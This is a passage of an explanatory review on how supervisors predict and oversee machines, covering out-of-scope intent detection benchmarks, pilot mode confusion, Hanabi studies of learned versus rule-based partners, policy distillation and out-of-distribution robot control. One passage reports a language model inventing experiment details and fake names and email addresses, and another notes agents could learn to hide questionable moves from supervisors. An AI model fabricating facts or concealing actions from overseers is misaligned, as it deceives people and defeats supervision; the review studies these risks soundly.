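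For a supervisor, the request for help is the most useful part of this design. A robot standing still in a gallery could be doing many things, but if it asks for its emergency button to be released, everyone nearby knows what is wrong. This works only for faults that the software can detect and that somebody has written a request for. In the STRANDS project, an earlier set of long robot deployments, the robots first tried to recover without help by waiting and trying again, or by reversing the last few seconds of movement. About a third of failures still ended with a request for human help. A person who sees such a robot back away from a doorway cannot tell whether it is running a recovery routine or has changed its destination.

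Departing visitors were harder to detect. At certain points, Lindsey asked for confirmation before moving on, and it ended the tour if nobody answered within a minute. If a visitor left just after confirming, the robot presumably travelled to the next exhibit alone. While it waited for an answer, the robot would have looked the same to a guard across the room whether the visitor had left or was still deciding.

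The rarest failure in the table began with the supervisors. Museum staff could close part of the gallery to the robot at any moment, for instance when a teacher did not want it to distract a class. If Lindsey was already inside that area, it stopped where it was and asked visitors to fetch a member of staff to push it out. In 44 cases this had not worked by the end of the task. The order therefore kept the robot inside the closed area, which follows from the rule but is probably not what the staff expected.

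### Requests that are not on the list

Developers can test chatbots and voice assistants for the same problem with thousands of requests at a time. Many of these systems have a fixed list of *intents*, the kinds of request they can act on, such as checking a balance or transferring money. A classifier assigns each request to one of them. A request that matches none is *out of scope*, and a well-designed system recognises this and tells the user it can't help.

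Larson, Mahendran and colleagues built the standard test in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). It has 150 intents in ten areas of life, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests in the same style. One such request is "create a contact labeled mom", which a system that can send a text to mom might easily get wrong. They measured *recall*, the share of out-of-scope requests that the system recognised as such. They put recall ahead of avoiding false alarms because a system that misses an out-of-scope request gives a completely wrong answer, while a false alarm only makes the user try again.

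The best classifier at the time, BERT, assigned about 97% of in-scope requests to the right intent but recognised only 40% of those out of scope. With 250 out-of-scope training examples instead of 100, that share rose to 59%, and no system recognised more than 66%. Out-of-scope examples are hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues asked people to write requests that the system could not handle, about three in ten were ones it could.

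Seven years later, Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU*, ran the same benchmark with two kinds of system. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the benchmark's examples. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose language model, the list of intents but no examples. RoBERTa recognised 58.1% of out-of-scope requests, almost exactly what BERT had achieved with the same amount of training data. Claude Haiku recognised 85.6%. This suggests the progress came from using a different kind of system, though Rodrigues and Vas tested only one of each.

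Claude Haiku also rejected more requests that it should have accepted. The scores that Rodrigues and Vas report imply that RoBERTa was right about 98% of the time when it declared a request out of scope, and Claude Haiku about 84%. A supervisor reading RoBERTa's log could therefore trust its refusals, but the log would not mark the 419 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests that RoBERTa wrongly assigned to an intent.

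Crowdworkers wrote the requests in that benchmark. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used 6,492 real customer requests to their company's dialogue system, which has 42 intents, in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. They paired a classifier with Llama 3.1-8B, a language model, which chose one of the classifier's three best guesses or rejected them all. When every request went to the language model, it recognised 40% of those out of scope. Training it on a few examples per intent raised this to 70%, but in both cases only about half of the requests it rejected were out of scope. Real customers' requests may be harder to handle than crowdworkers', but Llama 3.1-8B is also older and weaker than Claude Haiku 4.5, and we can't separate these explanations using the two studies.

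Adding intents to a system's list lets it handle more requests correctly, but can make it harder to detect the requests the list still doesn't cover. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) trained several detectors on part of a list of intents and treated the rest as out of scope. Every detector scored worse as its share of known intents grew, which Xu and colleagues attribute to greater overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. Part of the drop may come from their measure, which falls automatically when fewer of the test requests are out of scope. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) provides some separate support. On one of its two collections of conversations, every language model tested got better at spotting out-of-scope requests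 when it had fewer intents to choose from.

### Replacing the script with a flexible model

Rodrigues and Vas also tested something closer to moving a system into a new workplace. They split the 150 intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, because it could only output labels it had been trained on. Claude Haiku, given the list of intents for each app, scored 94.3% on the first and 93.9% on the second.

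The zero follows from how the test was set up, and the comparison is better evidence about maintenance than about surprise. The language model was given a written list of the second app's intents, so its designer had planned for these requests. One of the two researchers also works for a company whose voice product needs a new list of intents for each customer, the situation where the language model has the greatest advantage. Both systems only had to name an intent. Neither had to carry out a task while a user changed her mind halfway through, which is where Suchman's users got into trouble.

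Axelsson and colleagues describe an incident in which a more flexible system also failed when people asked unexpected questions. A research team was preparing a robot to talk to passengers on public transport. A human operator could not type answers to unexpected questions fast enough, so the team tried a language model instead. When they asked the robot why it was in the vehicle and who was running the experiment, it made up details of the experiment and gave plausible names and email addresses of people who did not exist. The team instructed the model not to make up details about the experiment. But they had brought it in to answer questions that nobody could list beforehand, and fixing each such problem as it appeared would never end, so they went back to having the operator type.

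A scripted robot would have stalled or given an unrelated answer, and most passengers would have noticed. The invented answer fitted the question, so only someone who already knew the facts could tell it was false. Replacing a script with a flexible model can therefore make a failure much harder for a supervisor to notice. This is one episode from informal testing, so it does not show how often current models behave like this.

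In Zaera and colleagues' system, the classifier answers when a separate score suggests that its guess is reliable, and the language model decides the rest. This saves money and time. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, the classifier took 2.4 milliseconds per request and the language model took about a second. But the arrangement also adds a step to correcting a wrong answer, because a supervisor has to find out whether the error came from the classifier, the language model or the score that chose between them.

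### Fully specified and still opaque

The failures so far came from people behaving in ways the designers did not foresee, but supervisors can lose track of a machine even when it is doing exactly what its designers intended. The best-known evidence comes from airline pilots, who supervise the automation in their aircraft. They are responsible for the flight, have trained for years, and can switch the automation off.

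Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) reviewed this evidence in *Automation Surprises*. An automation surprise occurs when the aircraft does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect, although the automation is working as designed. A common cause is *mode confusion*. A mode is a setting that changes what an input does, and a pilot who is wrong about the current mode can give a sensible command and get a dangerous result.

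On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent. Entering 3.3 in one mode set an angle of 3.3 degrees, while entering 33 in the other set a rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is about four times as steep at approach speed. Confusion between these modes is the usual explanation for a crash near Strasbourg in 1992 that killed 87 people. The manufacturer had access to all of the autopilot's logic, and a pilot who knew the mode could have predicted the descent exactly.

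Modes can also change without a command from the crew. When an aircraft reaches its target altitude, the automation switches from climbing to holding level, and it may switch again to keep the speed within safe limits. Each switch follows a written rule, but the crew may be looking at something else. A small label on the display changes, and the aircraft may not behave differently until later. Pilots who missed the switch then have to work out what happened from the aircraft's behaviour.

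In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested how closely pilots watch these labels. They had 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly an hour-long flight in a full simulator, with several difficult events involving the automation. They tracked the pilots' eyes and tested their understanding of the system. The pilots looked at basic flight information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when one changed by itself. Sometimes they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The simulator sessions included more trouble than an ordinary flight, so they don't show how often these failures happen in service.

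A person who has read a machine's rules also needs to know which ones are active to predict what it will do. For example, if a delivery robot ignores its weight rule while returning to charge, a technician has to know whether it is returning to charge to predict how it will respond to a parcel. Ten such settings, each on or off, give 1,024 combinations, so a technician could understand every setting separately and still be unable to say what the robot will do.

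Copier users had a similar problem. They often understood the instruction on the screen but didn't know which part of the job the program had reached. A cockpit can at least display the mode, as the 747's did, but the eye-tracking results suggest that a display is not enough if the supervisor has no reason to look at it when the mode changes.

### When is fixed behaviour the better choice?

People can still examine fixed behaviour before anyone relies on it, which is its main advantage. An engineer who read the copier's plan for loose documents could have worked out that a single page would satisfy the requirement for "all" the originals. For bound documents, she could run every combination of sensor readings and confirm that the copier never prints with its cover open. A regulator can certify a result like that because the program that passed the test will do the same thing next year. Once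 somebody finds a fault, such as Lindsey stopping inside a closed area, a programmer can change the rule and check that the change worked.

The guarantee covers how the machine responds to its inputs, but not whether those inputs mean what the designer assumed, and the copier failed because they didn't. Suchman considered adding a check for a single page. It would catch this pair's mistake, but it would also prompt everyone who really had only one page, and other versions of the same misunderstanding would be harder to test for.

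Fixed systems can also be more accurate within a narrow range. Rodrigues and Vas ran a second benchmark, ATIS, made up of requests for flight information, about 71% of which are of a single kind. RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude Haiku 84.1%. Part of the gap came from awkward combined labels that Claude Haiku had never seen examples of, but even a much simpler word-counting classifier scored 95.2%.

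How often a fixed system fails therefore depends heavily on its users. On the 150-intent benchmark, RoBERTa was wrong on 4.0% of in-scope requests and 41.9% of out-of-scope ones, and Claude Haiku was wrong on 10.8% and 14.4%. If those rates held for any mixture of requests, each system would get the following share of all requests wrong.

| Share of requests out of scope | RoBERTa wrong | Claude Haiku wrong |
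|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| 68% | 29.8% | 13.2% |

The trained classifier does better when fewer than about one in five requests are out of scope. A deployed system can be far above that level: the 68% in the last row is the proportion in test data from a real gaming company's chatbot, one of the public collections that Zaera and colleagues used. The benchmark's designers set its proportion at 18%, close to the point where the two systems tie. Overall accuracy on such a test is therefore little help in predicting how a system will perform in a particular workplace until somebody has counted how often people there make out-of-scope requests.

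The totals also count all mistakes equally. Even at 5%, where RoBERTa makes about half as many errors overall as Claude Haiku, it acts on an unsupported request three times as often, in 2.1% of all requests compared with 0.7%. Acting on an unsupported request produces an irrelevant answer in a chatbot, but in a machine that moves or spends money it may matter more than all the needless refusals combined.

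The mixture also changes as people learn. Suchman deliberately chose first-time users because practised users no longer show the work it takes to understand a machine. Part of what users learn is that the copier responds only to actions, not explanations. Her tapes therefore make the copier look worse than it would have looked to an office secretary after a month. A hospital's nurses would likewise learn what the delivery robot cannot do and stop asking it for those things, but new visitors who had not learned this would arrive every day.

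## Are learned policies harder to understand than hand-written rules?

Engineers can read hand-written rules but not a large neural network. It is less clear whether learned policies are also harder to understand for a supervisor who only watches the agent, like the nurse at the ward door. Much of the evidence on how people interpret learned and hand-written behaviour comes from a card game.

### A partner who can only give hints

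In two-player Hanabi, each player sees her partner's cards but not her own. The pair tries to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On her turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in her partner's hand. The pair starts with eight tokens and earns one back for each discard. The game ends after three wrongly played cards, and the highest possible score is 25.

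The players may not communicate in any other way, so a good hint has to convey more than it literally shows. If your partner points out a single 2 just after someone plays a 1, she probably wants you to play it. Each player must infer the other's aim from her actions, and the pair loses points when they infer wrongly.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) had 29 people play Hanabi with two AI partners. SmartBot follows hand-written rules. Other-Play is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. It was designed to cooperate with partners it had not trained with. Participants played three games with each partner without knowing which was which. Siu and colleagues expected participants to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

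The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), although an experiment with 29 people could have missed a modest difference. But when participants compared the two partners at the end, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which partner they had trusted more and understood more. They had no clear preference on the remaining question, about mental workload.

Participants also rated each partner after every game. For the statement "I understand the agent's intentions", the difference between the partners' ratings depended on the player's experience (p = 0.024). Novices rated the two about equally, while experts rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot. Experts also rated Other-Play lower than novices did, but the two groups' ratings of SmartBot did not differ significantly.

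The comparison between experts and novices is weaker than its small p-values suggest. There were only 19 experts and 10 novices, and Siu and colleagues counted anyone who rated their own experience at 5 or below on a seven-point scale as a novice. The statistics also appear to treat three ratings from the same person as independent observations. But the gaps were large, and they have a plausible explanation. Experienced players know many conventions, such as what it means to point out a newly drawn card, and rely on them to recognise situations quickly. A partner who breaks the conventions makes that knowledge useless, which affects novices less because they have fewer expectations.

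This is a matter of explicability, because it depends on the observer's existing model of a good player. SmartBot's programmer gave it common human conventions, so experts saw play close to their own. That advantage has little to do with being rule-based. The experiment therefore compared familiar conventions with unfamiliar ones as much as it compared rules with learning.

### How agents develop private conventions

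The usual way to train a game-playing agent is *self-play*, where it plays with copies of itself. In a cooperative game, the copies can develop conventions that no outsider knows. Suppose an agent happens to give a blue hint when its partner's fifth card is useless, and the partner discards that card. The pair does well, so training strengthens both habits. After millions of games, a blue hint reliably means "discard your fifth card", although nothing about blue suggests it.

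Siu and colleagues collected published results that show how much this can matter. The table gives average scores out of 25 for some of the agents. The scores come from different experiments, so only the large differences are informative.

| Agent | Type | With a copy of itself | With other AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written | 23.0 | n/a | n/a |
| Intentional AI | Hand-written | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
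| SAD | Learned | 24.0 | 3.0 | n/a |
| SAD+Aux | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

SAD, which learned by self-play, plays nearly perfectly with a copy of itself but is almost useless with anyone else. SAD+Aux also learned to predict whether each of its cards was playable. That made it a good partner for other AI agents but still a poor one for people. Intentional AI, whose designers based its rules on principles of human conversation, is a much weaker player, but it scored higher with people than with a copy of itself.

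Other-Play discourages agents from learning conventions that rest on an arbitrary choice. For example, "blue means discard" would work just as well with red, so two agents trained separately would probably choose different colours and misread each other. But Siu and colleagues note that some Other-Play agents still use a convention of this kind, in which a colour hint tells a partner to discard the fifth card. They also note that the method assumes a partner optimised for playing with strangers, whereas human players usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterwards.

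A hospital that trained its delivery robots together could run into the same problem. Two robots might learn that a short pause at a junction means "you take the lift". Both would behave efficiently, but a nurse who saw the pause would have no way to know it was a message and might reasonably take it for a fault.

### Learning without private conventions

Off-belief learning is a training method that prevents such conventions from getting started. It changes what an agent concludes from its partner's moves. Suppose a player is considering what her own hand $h$ might be after her partner makes the move $m$. By the same rule that the nurse used to infer the robot's goal,

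$$P(h\mid m)\propto P(m\mid h)\,P(h)$$

In self-play, $P(m\mid h)$ comes from the partner's actual policy, so any habit the partner has provides information. Suppose, for example, that the fifth card has a 30% chance of being useless, and that the partner gives a blue hint 60% of the time when the card is useless and 5% when it isn't. After a blue hint, the chance that the card is useless rises to 84%, so it makes sense to discard it.

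At the first level of off-belief learning, the agent treats the partner's move as conveying only the facts it reveals. In effect, $P(m\mid h)$ is the same for every hand that the hint could truthfully describe. The blue hint shows which cards are blue but leaves the chance that the fifth card is useless at about 30%. The agent therefore has no reason to discard that card, so the partner gains nothing by hinting this way and the convention never develops.

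An agent that only took hints literally would miss a lot, so the method has further levels. A level-two agent learns to play with a level-one partner. It can infer more from the partner's choice of hint, but only what follows from the partner playing at level one. A level-three agent learns to play with a level-two partner, and so on. Any conventions that appear can be traced back, level by level, to the literal meaning of the hints.

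Separately trained agents should then arrive at similar conventions, and they do. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that level-four agents averaged 24.2 when paired with an exact copy and 23.9 when paired with an agent trained separately in the same way. Other-Play agents averaged 23.9 with a copy and 23.0 with a separately trained agent.

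Siu and colleagues then tested eight agents with 241 people. Three of the agents were rule-based, including one that moved at random, and five were learned. Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated them on statements about teamwork, trust, predictability and whether the person understood the agent's intentions. The researchers added six of these ratings into one teamwork score.

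The off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues conclude that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one, which the 2021 experiment had left open. The result doesn't show directly that people understood the off-belief agents better, because understanding was only one part of the rating. These agents also scored higher in games with people than Other-Play did, and people may like a partner they do well with. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the correlation between game scores and teamwork ratings was only 0.20 when the random agent was excluded.

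The later, larger study does not settle how SmartBot compares with Other-Play. In the main text, Siu and colleagues describe the two agents' teamwork ratings as comparable and present this as support for their 2021 result, a clear preference for SmartBot. In an appendix, they write that Other-Play and a related agent, Any-Play, had markedly lower ratings than the other agents. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so the study should not count as a replication of the 2021 result.

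Learned agents can also acquire human conventions from records of human play. One such agent, piKL3, achieved some of the best results with human partners, according to its developers, but Siu and colleagues couldn't include it in their study because the developers had not released it. Siu and colleagues suspect that such training also has a gap, since games between people probably don't show how a person plays after losing trust in a machine.

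### When a learned partner looks incompetent

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) found a much worse result for a learned partner. They had 94 students play two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent called Piers, and a learned agent called Rainbow. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, the person averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. On the item about predictability, the person and Piers both averaged 3.7 and Rainbow 2.3.

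Before rating a partner, the students learned whether it was a person or a machine. Knowing this could have affected the small difference between the person and Piers, but it can't easily explain the large one between Piers and Rainbow, which were both machines.

Rainbow's training is a more likely explanation. It had learned Hanabi by playing only with Piers, and agents trained with a single partner usually make more mistakes with anyone else. Attig and colleagues wanted partners of clearly different quality to test their questionnaire, and they expected Rainbow to come last. Piers's rules, like SmartBot's, were based on human play. The experiment shows that people notice when an agent has learned to cooperate with somebody else, but it provides little evidence about learned policies in general.

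Bad moves may explain part of the low ratings. In the 241-person study, Siu and colleagues counted how often each agent made moves that a person could immediately see were bad, such as discarding a card that the available hints showed to be playable. Agents that made such moves more often had lower teamwork ratings. With the random agent excluded, the fitted line drops by 9 points on a 35-point scale for each additional percentage point of such discards.

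That figure is an extrapolation. Apart from the random agent, every agent made such a discard on at most 0.5% of its turns, so a difference of one percentage point is at least twice as large as any difference among these agents. The random agent did it on 4.1% of its turns, where the line would predict a drop of 37 points, more than the whole scale. Including the random agent reduces the slope to about 2.5 points. The other seven agents also differed in many other ways, so the line can't show how much of the drop these discards caused.

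Better evidence comes from a button that participants could press whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the hints had already shown that the card was unplayable. Such plays made up only about 1% of the agents' moves when they played with each other, so people evidently noticed them.

Of all the measurements in these studies, the button presses come closest to what a supervisor does. They suggest that a supervisor might often object to something other than an obvious mistake, since the discarded card was known to be playable in only 13% of the presses that followed a discard. The other discards may have been subtler errors, or good moves that the person did not understand. The button had no effect on the game, so participants had no reason to hold back. A nurse whose button stops a medicine delivery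 would probably press it less freely.

Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look bad but aren't, or explaining such moves to people beforehand. Their example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Observers first thought it was a mistake and later saw it as decisive. Avoiding such moves may be worth a slightly lower score when the agent is a person's teammate, but training an agent to avoid them is riskier when a person supervises it, because the agent could also become better at hiding moves the supervisor should question.

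### Turning a network into rules

If people find hand-written rules easier to read, developers can train a neural network and then convert it into something that looks like hand-written rules. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) describe this procedure, called *distillation*, in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*.

In the simplest version, the trained network plays while a program records every state the network encounters and the action it chooses. The program then fits a small model, such as a decision tree, that picks the same actions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, where each answer leads to another question or to an action.

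In this version, the tree's mistakes can take it into states that the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. An improved version, called DAgger, lets the tree act and records the states it reaches. For each state, DAgger looks up what the network would have done, adds the answer to the examples and fits a new tree. It repeats this several times. In Kohler and colleagues' experiments with simple control problems and simulated robots, this worked better than copying the network once.

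The result can also be a short program. One of Kohler and colleagues' examples controls a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Given the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$, the program calculates a score for each action and takes the action with the highest one:

$$\text{left}=0.969x-30.830v+0.575$$

$$\text{no push}=-0.205x+22.592v-0.63$$

$$\text{right}=-0.763x+8.237v+0.054$$

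When the car is at $x=-0.5$ and moving right at $v=0.01$, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the program pushes right. When the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so it pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can predict the action exactly, but a reader has to try several states before noticing that the strategy is roughly to push the car in the direction it is already moving. A person who watched the car for a minute might notice this sooner.

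### Measuring how easy a policy is to simulate

Testing simulatability on people means having them work out a policy's actions from its description. This is slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that could stand in for human readers. Following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, they distinguish between working out one action in one state and reading the whole policy.

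They estimated the effort of working out one action by how long a computer took to do it, and the effort of reading the whole policy by its size in bytes. Both measures are necessary. In a large decision tree, for example, finding one action is quick because it means following a single path from top to bottom, but reading the whole tree may mean following hundreds of other paths.

These measurements would be misleading if one policy ran on heavily optimised software and another did not. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as step-by-step Python code with no loops or operations on whole tables of numbers, roughly as a person would work through it by hand. Otherwise, policies of very different sizes could get almost the same measurements.

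They produced about 40,000 small policies for simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari video games. The policies were linear formulas like those for the car, ordinary decision trees, trees whose questions combine several variables, and small neural networks. Trees produced actions faster than neural networks, but a neural network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

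No type of policy offered the best balance of performance and simulatability on every task. A small neural network was best for landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree was best for the video game Pong. On some tasks a simpler policy performed just as well as a more complex one, but on the game Seaquest, where the state consists of 180 numbers, no small policy performed well enough to count as solving the game. The number of variables in the state was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

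Kohler and colleagues compared their measurements with older user studies rather than testing them on people. Those studies found that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations, and that size affects how easily people understand models of the same type. The measurements agree with those findings, but a computer's running time doesn't reflect many things that affect human readers, such as whether they know what the variables mean.

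### What a person can learn from the rules

Meaningless variables are a serious problem in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), which distills networks that play the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner into decision trees. A separate network reduces each screen image to 16 numbers, and the trees test those numbers. One path through a Ms. Pac-Man tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, then ends at action 7. Each step is clear, but a reader cannot tell from the path whether Ms. Pac-Man is running from a ghost or chasing a cherry. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack meaning.

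Kohler and colleagues avoided this problem in their Atari games by using versions that describe the objects on the screen, so the conditions in their trees could refer to those objects. The delivery robot's weight rule is easy to read for the same reason. A technician knows what "weight" means but couldn't interpret an equally short rule about "feature 12".

To test whether people could use their tree, Qian and Zhao showed it to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, along with several Ms. Pac-Man states, and asked which action the tree would choose. This measures whether trained readers can follow the branches with the tree in front of them, but not whether they could predict the agent by watching it or say what it was trying to do.

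A distilled policy's score in a game doesn't show how closely it matches the original network. Qian and Zhao measured *fidelity*, the share of states in which the two choose the same action. A tree distilled from one of the Road Runner networks had a fidelity of only 54.7% but scored higher than the network. In Ms. Pac-Man, a model based on equations agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played badly, which can happen when the actions it fails to copy matter more than the ones it copies.

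The effect of low fidelity on a supervisor depends on which policy controls the agent. If the Road Runner tree replaces the network, a person who reads the tree's rules correctly will predict every action. If the network stays in control and the tree only describes it, the same person will be wrong about the agent in nearly half of the states. A hospital that receives a readable diagram of its robot's policy should therefore ask whether the diagram controls the robot or only describes the policy that does.

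A policy that runs on the distilled rules themselves regains some of the advantages of fixed behaviour. Kohler and colleagues describe how a program can check whether a spacecraft's policy would ever push it downwards when it is already close to the ground. If the program proves that no such state exists, the result holds for every landing, including those nobody has tried. In their tests of small neural networks, checks like this took much longer as the networks grew. The proof covers only the policy that was checked, so a proof about a tree may not hold for the network it was distilled from.

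### Familiar and unfamiliar states

Fidelity figures also depend on which states researchers use to measure them. Qian and Zhao fitted their Ms. Pac-Man trees to just 36 states, chosen because they seemed to lie between one action and another. *ReShap*, a later version of the method (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), instead used all the states the network visited during 1,000 games. This should give a better picture of what the network usually does, but it can't show what the network would do in states it has never visited.

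A decision tree gives an answer even in states that never came up in training, because every possible input leads down some path to an action. Suppose a technician has a tree distilled from a delivery robot's network, and no training run included a parcel on the tray. She can follow the branches for a tray that weighs too much and arrive at "return to the pharmacy". If the tree only describes the network, the robot may do something else, and the tree doesn't show that the two were never compared in this situation. If the tree controls the robot, her prediction will be right, and she can find out whether the action is a bad one before the first parcel arrives.

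The Hanabi experiments provide limited evidence about how people who watch an agent's behaviour, rather than read its rules, judge it in unfamiliar situations. The cards and rules were ordinary, but the human partners were unfamiliar to Other-Play and the off-belief agents, which had trained only with other AI agents. Experts rated Other-Play poorly, while the off-belief agents did well, so a learned policy can remain acceptable to people when its partner lies outside its training data. Nobody changed the game halfway through or gave the agents a position that could not normally occur, which would have been closer to an unanticipated situation.

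SmartBot also played with human partners, but its programmer had planned for them by including human conventions. Its good ratings in 2021 therefore don't show that hand-written rules stay readable in situations the programmer didn't plan for, and the experience of the copier's users shows that they may not.

### From teammates to supervisors

People in the Hanabi experiments played as the agent's teammates. They had to act on its hints and shared its score, but could not stop or correct it. No experiment asked them to predict its next move, so apart from the game scores, the results show only how well people felt they understood the agent. The 2021 scores suggest that this feeling does not always match performance, since people scored about as well with a partner they felt they understood less. But a score also depends on how well the agent plays, so it is a poor test of whether the person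 understood the agent.

Supervisors usually know the task well, so in that respect they are more likely to resemble the experts than the novices. If the difference Siu and colleagues found holds more widely, supervisors would find a learned agent harder to accept than newcomers would. That could be useful, since an expert who finds a move strange may have noticed a real fault. But she might also stop an agent that is doing something sensible in an unfamiliar way.

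Supervisors might also stop trying to understand the agent. Some of Siu and colleagues' participants reported a low mental workload when playing the card game with Other-Play because they had become frustrated and given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". A nurse who had given up on the delivery robot might also report that supervising it was easy, and a hospital that relied on a workload questionnaire could conclude from her answer that the robot was easy to understand.

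## How can a robot stay predictable outside its training data?

The learned Hanabi agents met unfamiliar partners, but the game stayed the same. *Imagining In-distribution States* (Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues, 2024) studies users who give a robot a job that its policy never learned. In the paper's example, Sally has watched her assistive robot arm carry cups of tea and coffee many times. She decides to water her flowers with it, so she has the arm carry a cup of water along the flower bed and turns its wrist on the way to pour the water out.

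The arm was trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for spilling. Once trained, it kept its cups level, so Sally has never seen what it does with a tipped one. If a cup tips, she expects the arm to continue along the flower bed, but it may start moving erratically.

Sheidlower and colleagues call this arrangement *partitioned control*. It splits the robot's possible actions into a set $A_U$ that the user controls (here, turning the wrist) and a set $A_R$ that the policy controls (here, all the arm's other movements). Unlike the joystick-controlled arms that Liu and colleagues studied, this arm does not infer what Sally wants. She supplies the new purpose herself and relies on the arm to behave as she remembers.

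### Acting as if the state were familiar

Sheidlower and colleagues' algorithm, IODA (Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions), needs a record $D$ of the states in runs the user has seen, a detector trained on $D$, and a measure of distance $d$ between states. "Out of distribution" here means unlike what the user has seen. The policy itself may have spilled many cups early in its training. At each moment, the algorithm works as follows:

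1. The detector checks whether the current state $s$ resembles the states in $D$.
2. If it does, the policy receives $s$ unchanged, so $\hat{s}=s$. If it doesn't, the program finds the nearest familiar state, $\hat{s}=\arg\min_{s'\in D} d(s,s')$.
3. The policy chooses the action it would take in that state, $a=\pi^*(\hat{s})$.
4. The robot combines $a$ with the user's command $u$ and carries out both from the real state.

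Suppose the state consists only of the cup's position and tilt, and the cup is 40 cm along the flower bed and tipped by 70 degrees. No familiar state has a cup tipped that far. The nearest familiar state might be a cup at 40 cm tipped by 2 degrees, where the policy's action is to keep moving, which is what Sally wants.

The choice of distance measure matters a great deal. Sheidlower and colleagues added up the differences between the numbers that describe the two states. With position in centimetres and tilt in degrees, the state at 40 cm is 68 units away, and the one at 150 cm with a tilt of 4 degrees is 176 units away. If the program measured position in metres, the distances would be 68 and 67.1, so the arm would act as if it were at the far end of the flower bed.

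The first test of IODA was a simulation in which a simulated user moved a point left and right while a learned policy moved it up and down. The user had to visit places outside the area where the policy normally worked before going to the final goal. One policy had learned to avoid leaving this area, and the user reached both places only half the time. Another had also learned not to move up or down while outside the area, which kept the user from reaching those places. With IODA, the user reached all of them and then the goal. The simulated user steered perfectly and could not be surprised, so this tested control more than predictability.

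Sheidlower and colleagues then had 18 people water "flowers" with a real arm, using beads for water and five containers on scales. Each person first watched the arm carry a cup to three places. They then tried to pour the beads evenly under three conditions, in varying order, with a minute for each. In one condition the policy was unaltered. In another, called STOP, the arm stopped moving along its path whenever it was spilling. The third used IODA. The score was the total shortfall from 68 grams per container,

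$$\phi=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max(68-b_i,\,0)$$

where $b_i$ is the weight of beads in container $i$, so someone who poured nothing would score 340.

Once the cup tipped, the unaltered policy often moved it away from the participant. People poured much better with IODA than with this policy, and said the arm's behaviour matched their expectations much more closely (p close to 0 for both). IODA's advantage over STOP was smaller, with p = 0.0064 for expectations and p = 0.020 for pouring. The pouring data were only about three times as likely if IODA and STOP differed as if they didn't.

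Nobody had told people that the arm would stop, but many worked out how to use STOP by trial and error. They took longer because the arm stood still while they poured. One sentence of instruction might have reduced IODA's advantage, which matters because stopping is the usual safety response.

People also poured better when the arm matched their expectations. Sheidlower and colleagues treat this strong correlation as evidence that meeting expectations is critical to performance. But IODA made the arm both easier to predict and better suited to even pouring, so differences between the three conditions could produce the correlation without either factor causing the other.

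### Do people expect the nearest familiar behaviour?

IODA assumes that a person who sees a robot in a new state expects it to do what it did in the most similar state she has seen. Sheidlower and colleagues call this assumption reasonable for many tasks but did not test it separately. Participants' ratings are consistent with it, but participants had just been told that the arm would carry the cup from one end of the flower bed to the other, which alone could have produced this expectation. The detector was also trained on runs recorded before the study, while each participant had watched only three deliveries, so "familiar" meant usual for the policy, which may differ from what was familiar to the participant.

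People may instead generalise from the robot's aim. Someone who has seen an arm keep every cup level could conclude that it avoids spills and expect it to straighten a tipped cup, as the principle of rational action would predict. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* describes another possibility, that people who trust a robot too much expect it to act correctly in situations it can't handle. The visitor who put a parcel on the delivery robot expected it to find her father, although no delivery she had seen suggested that it would.

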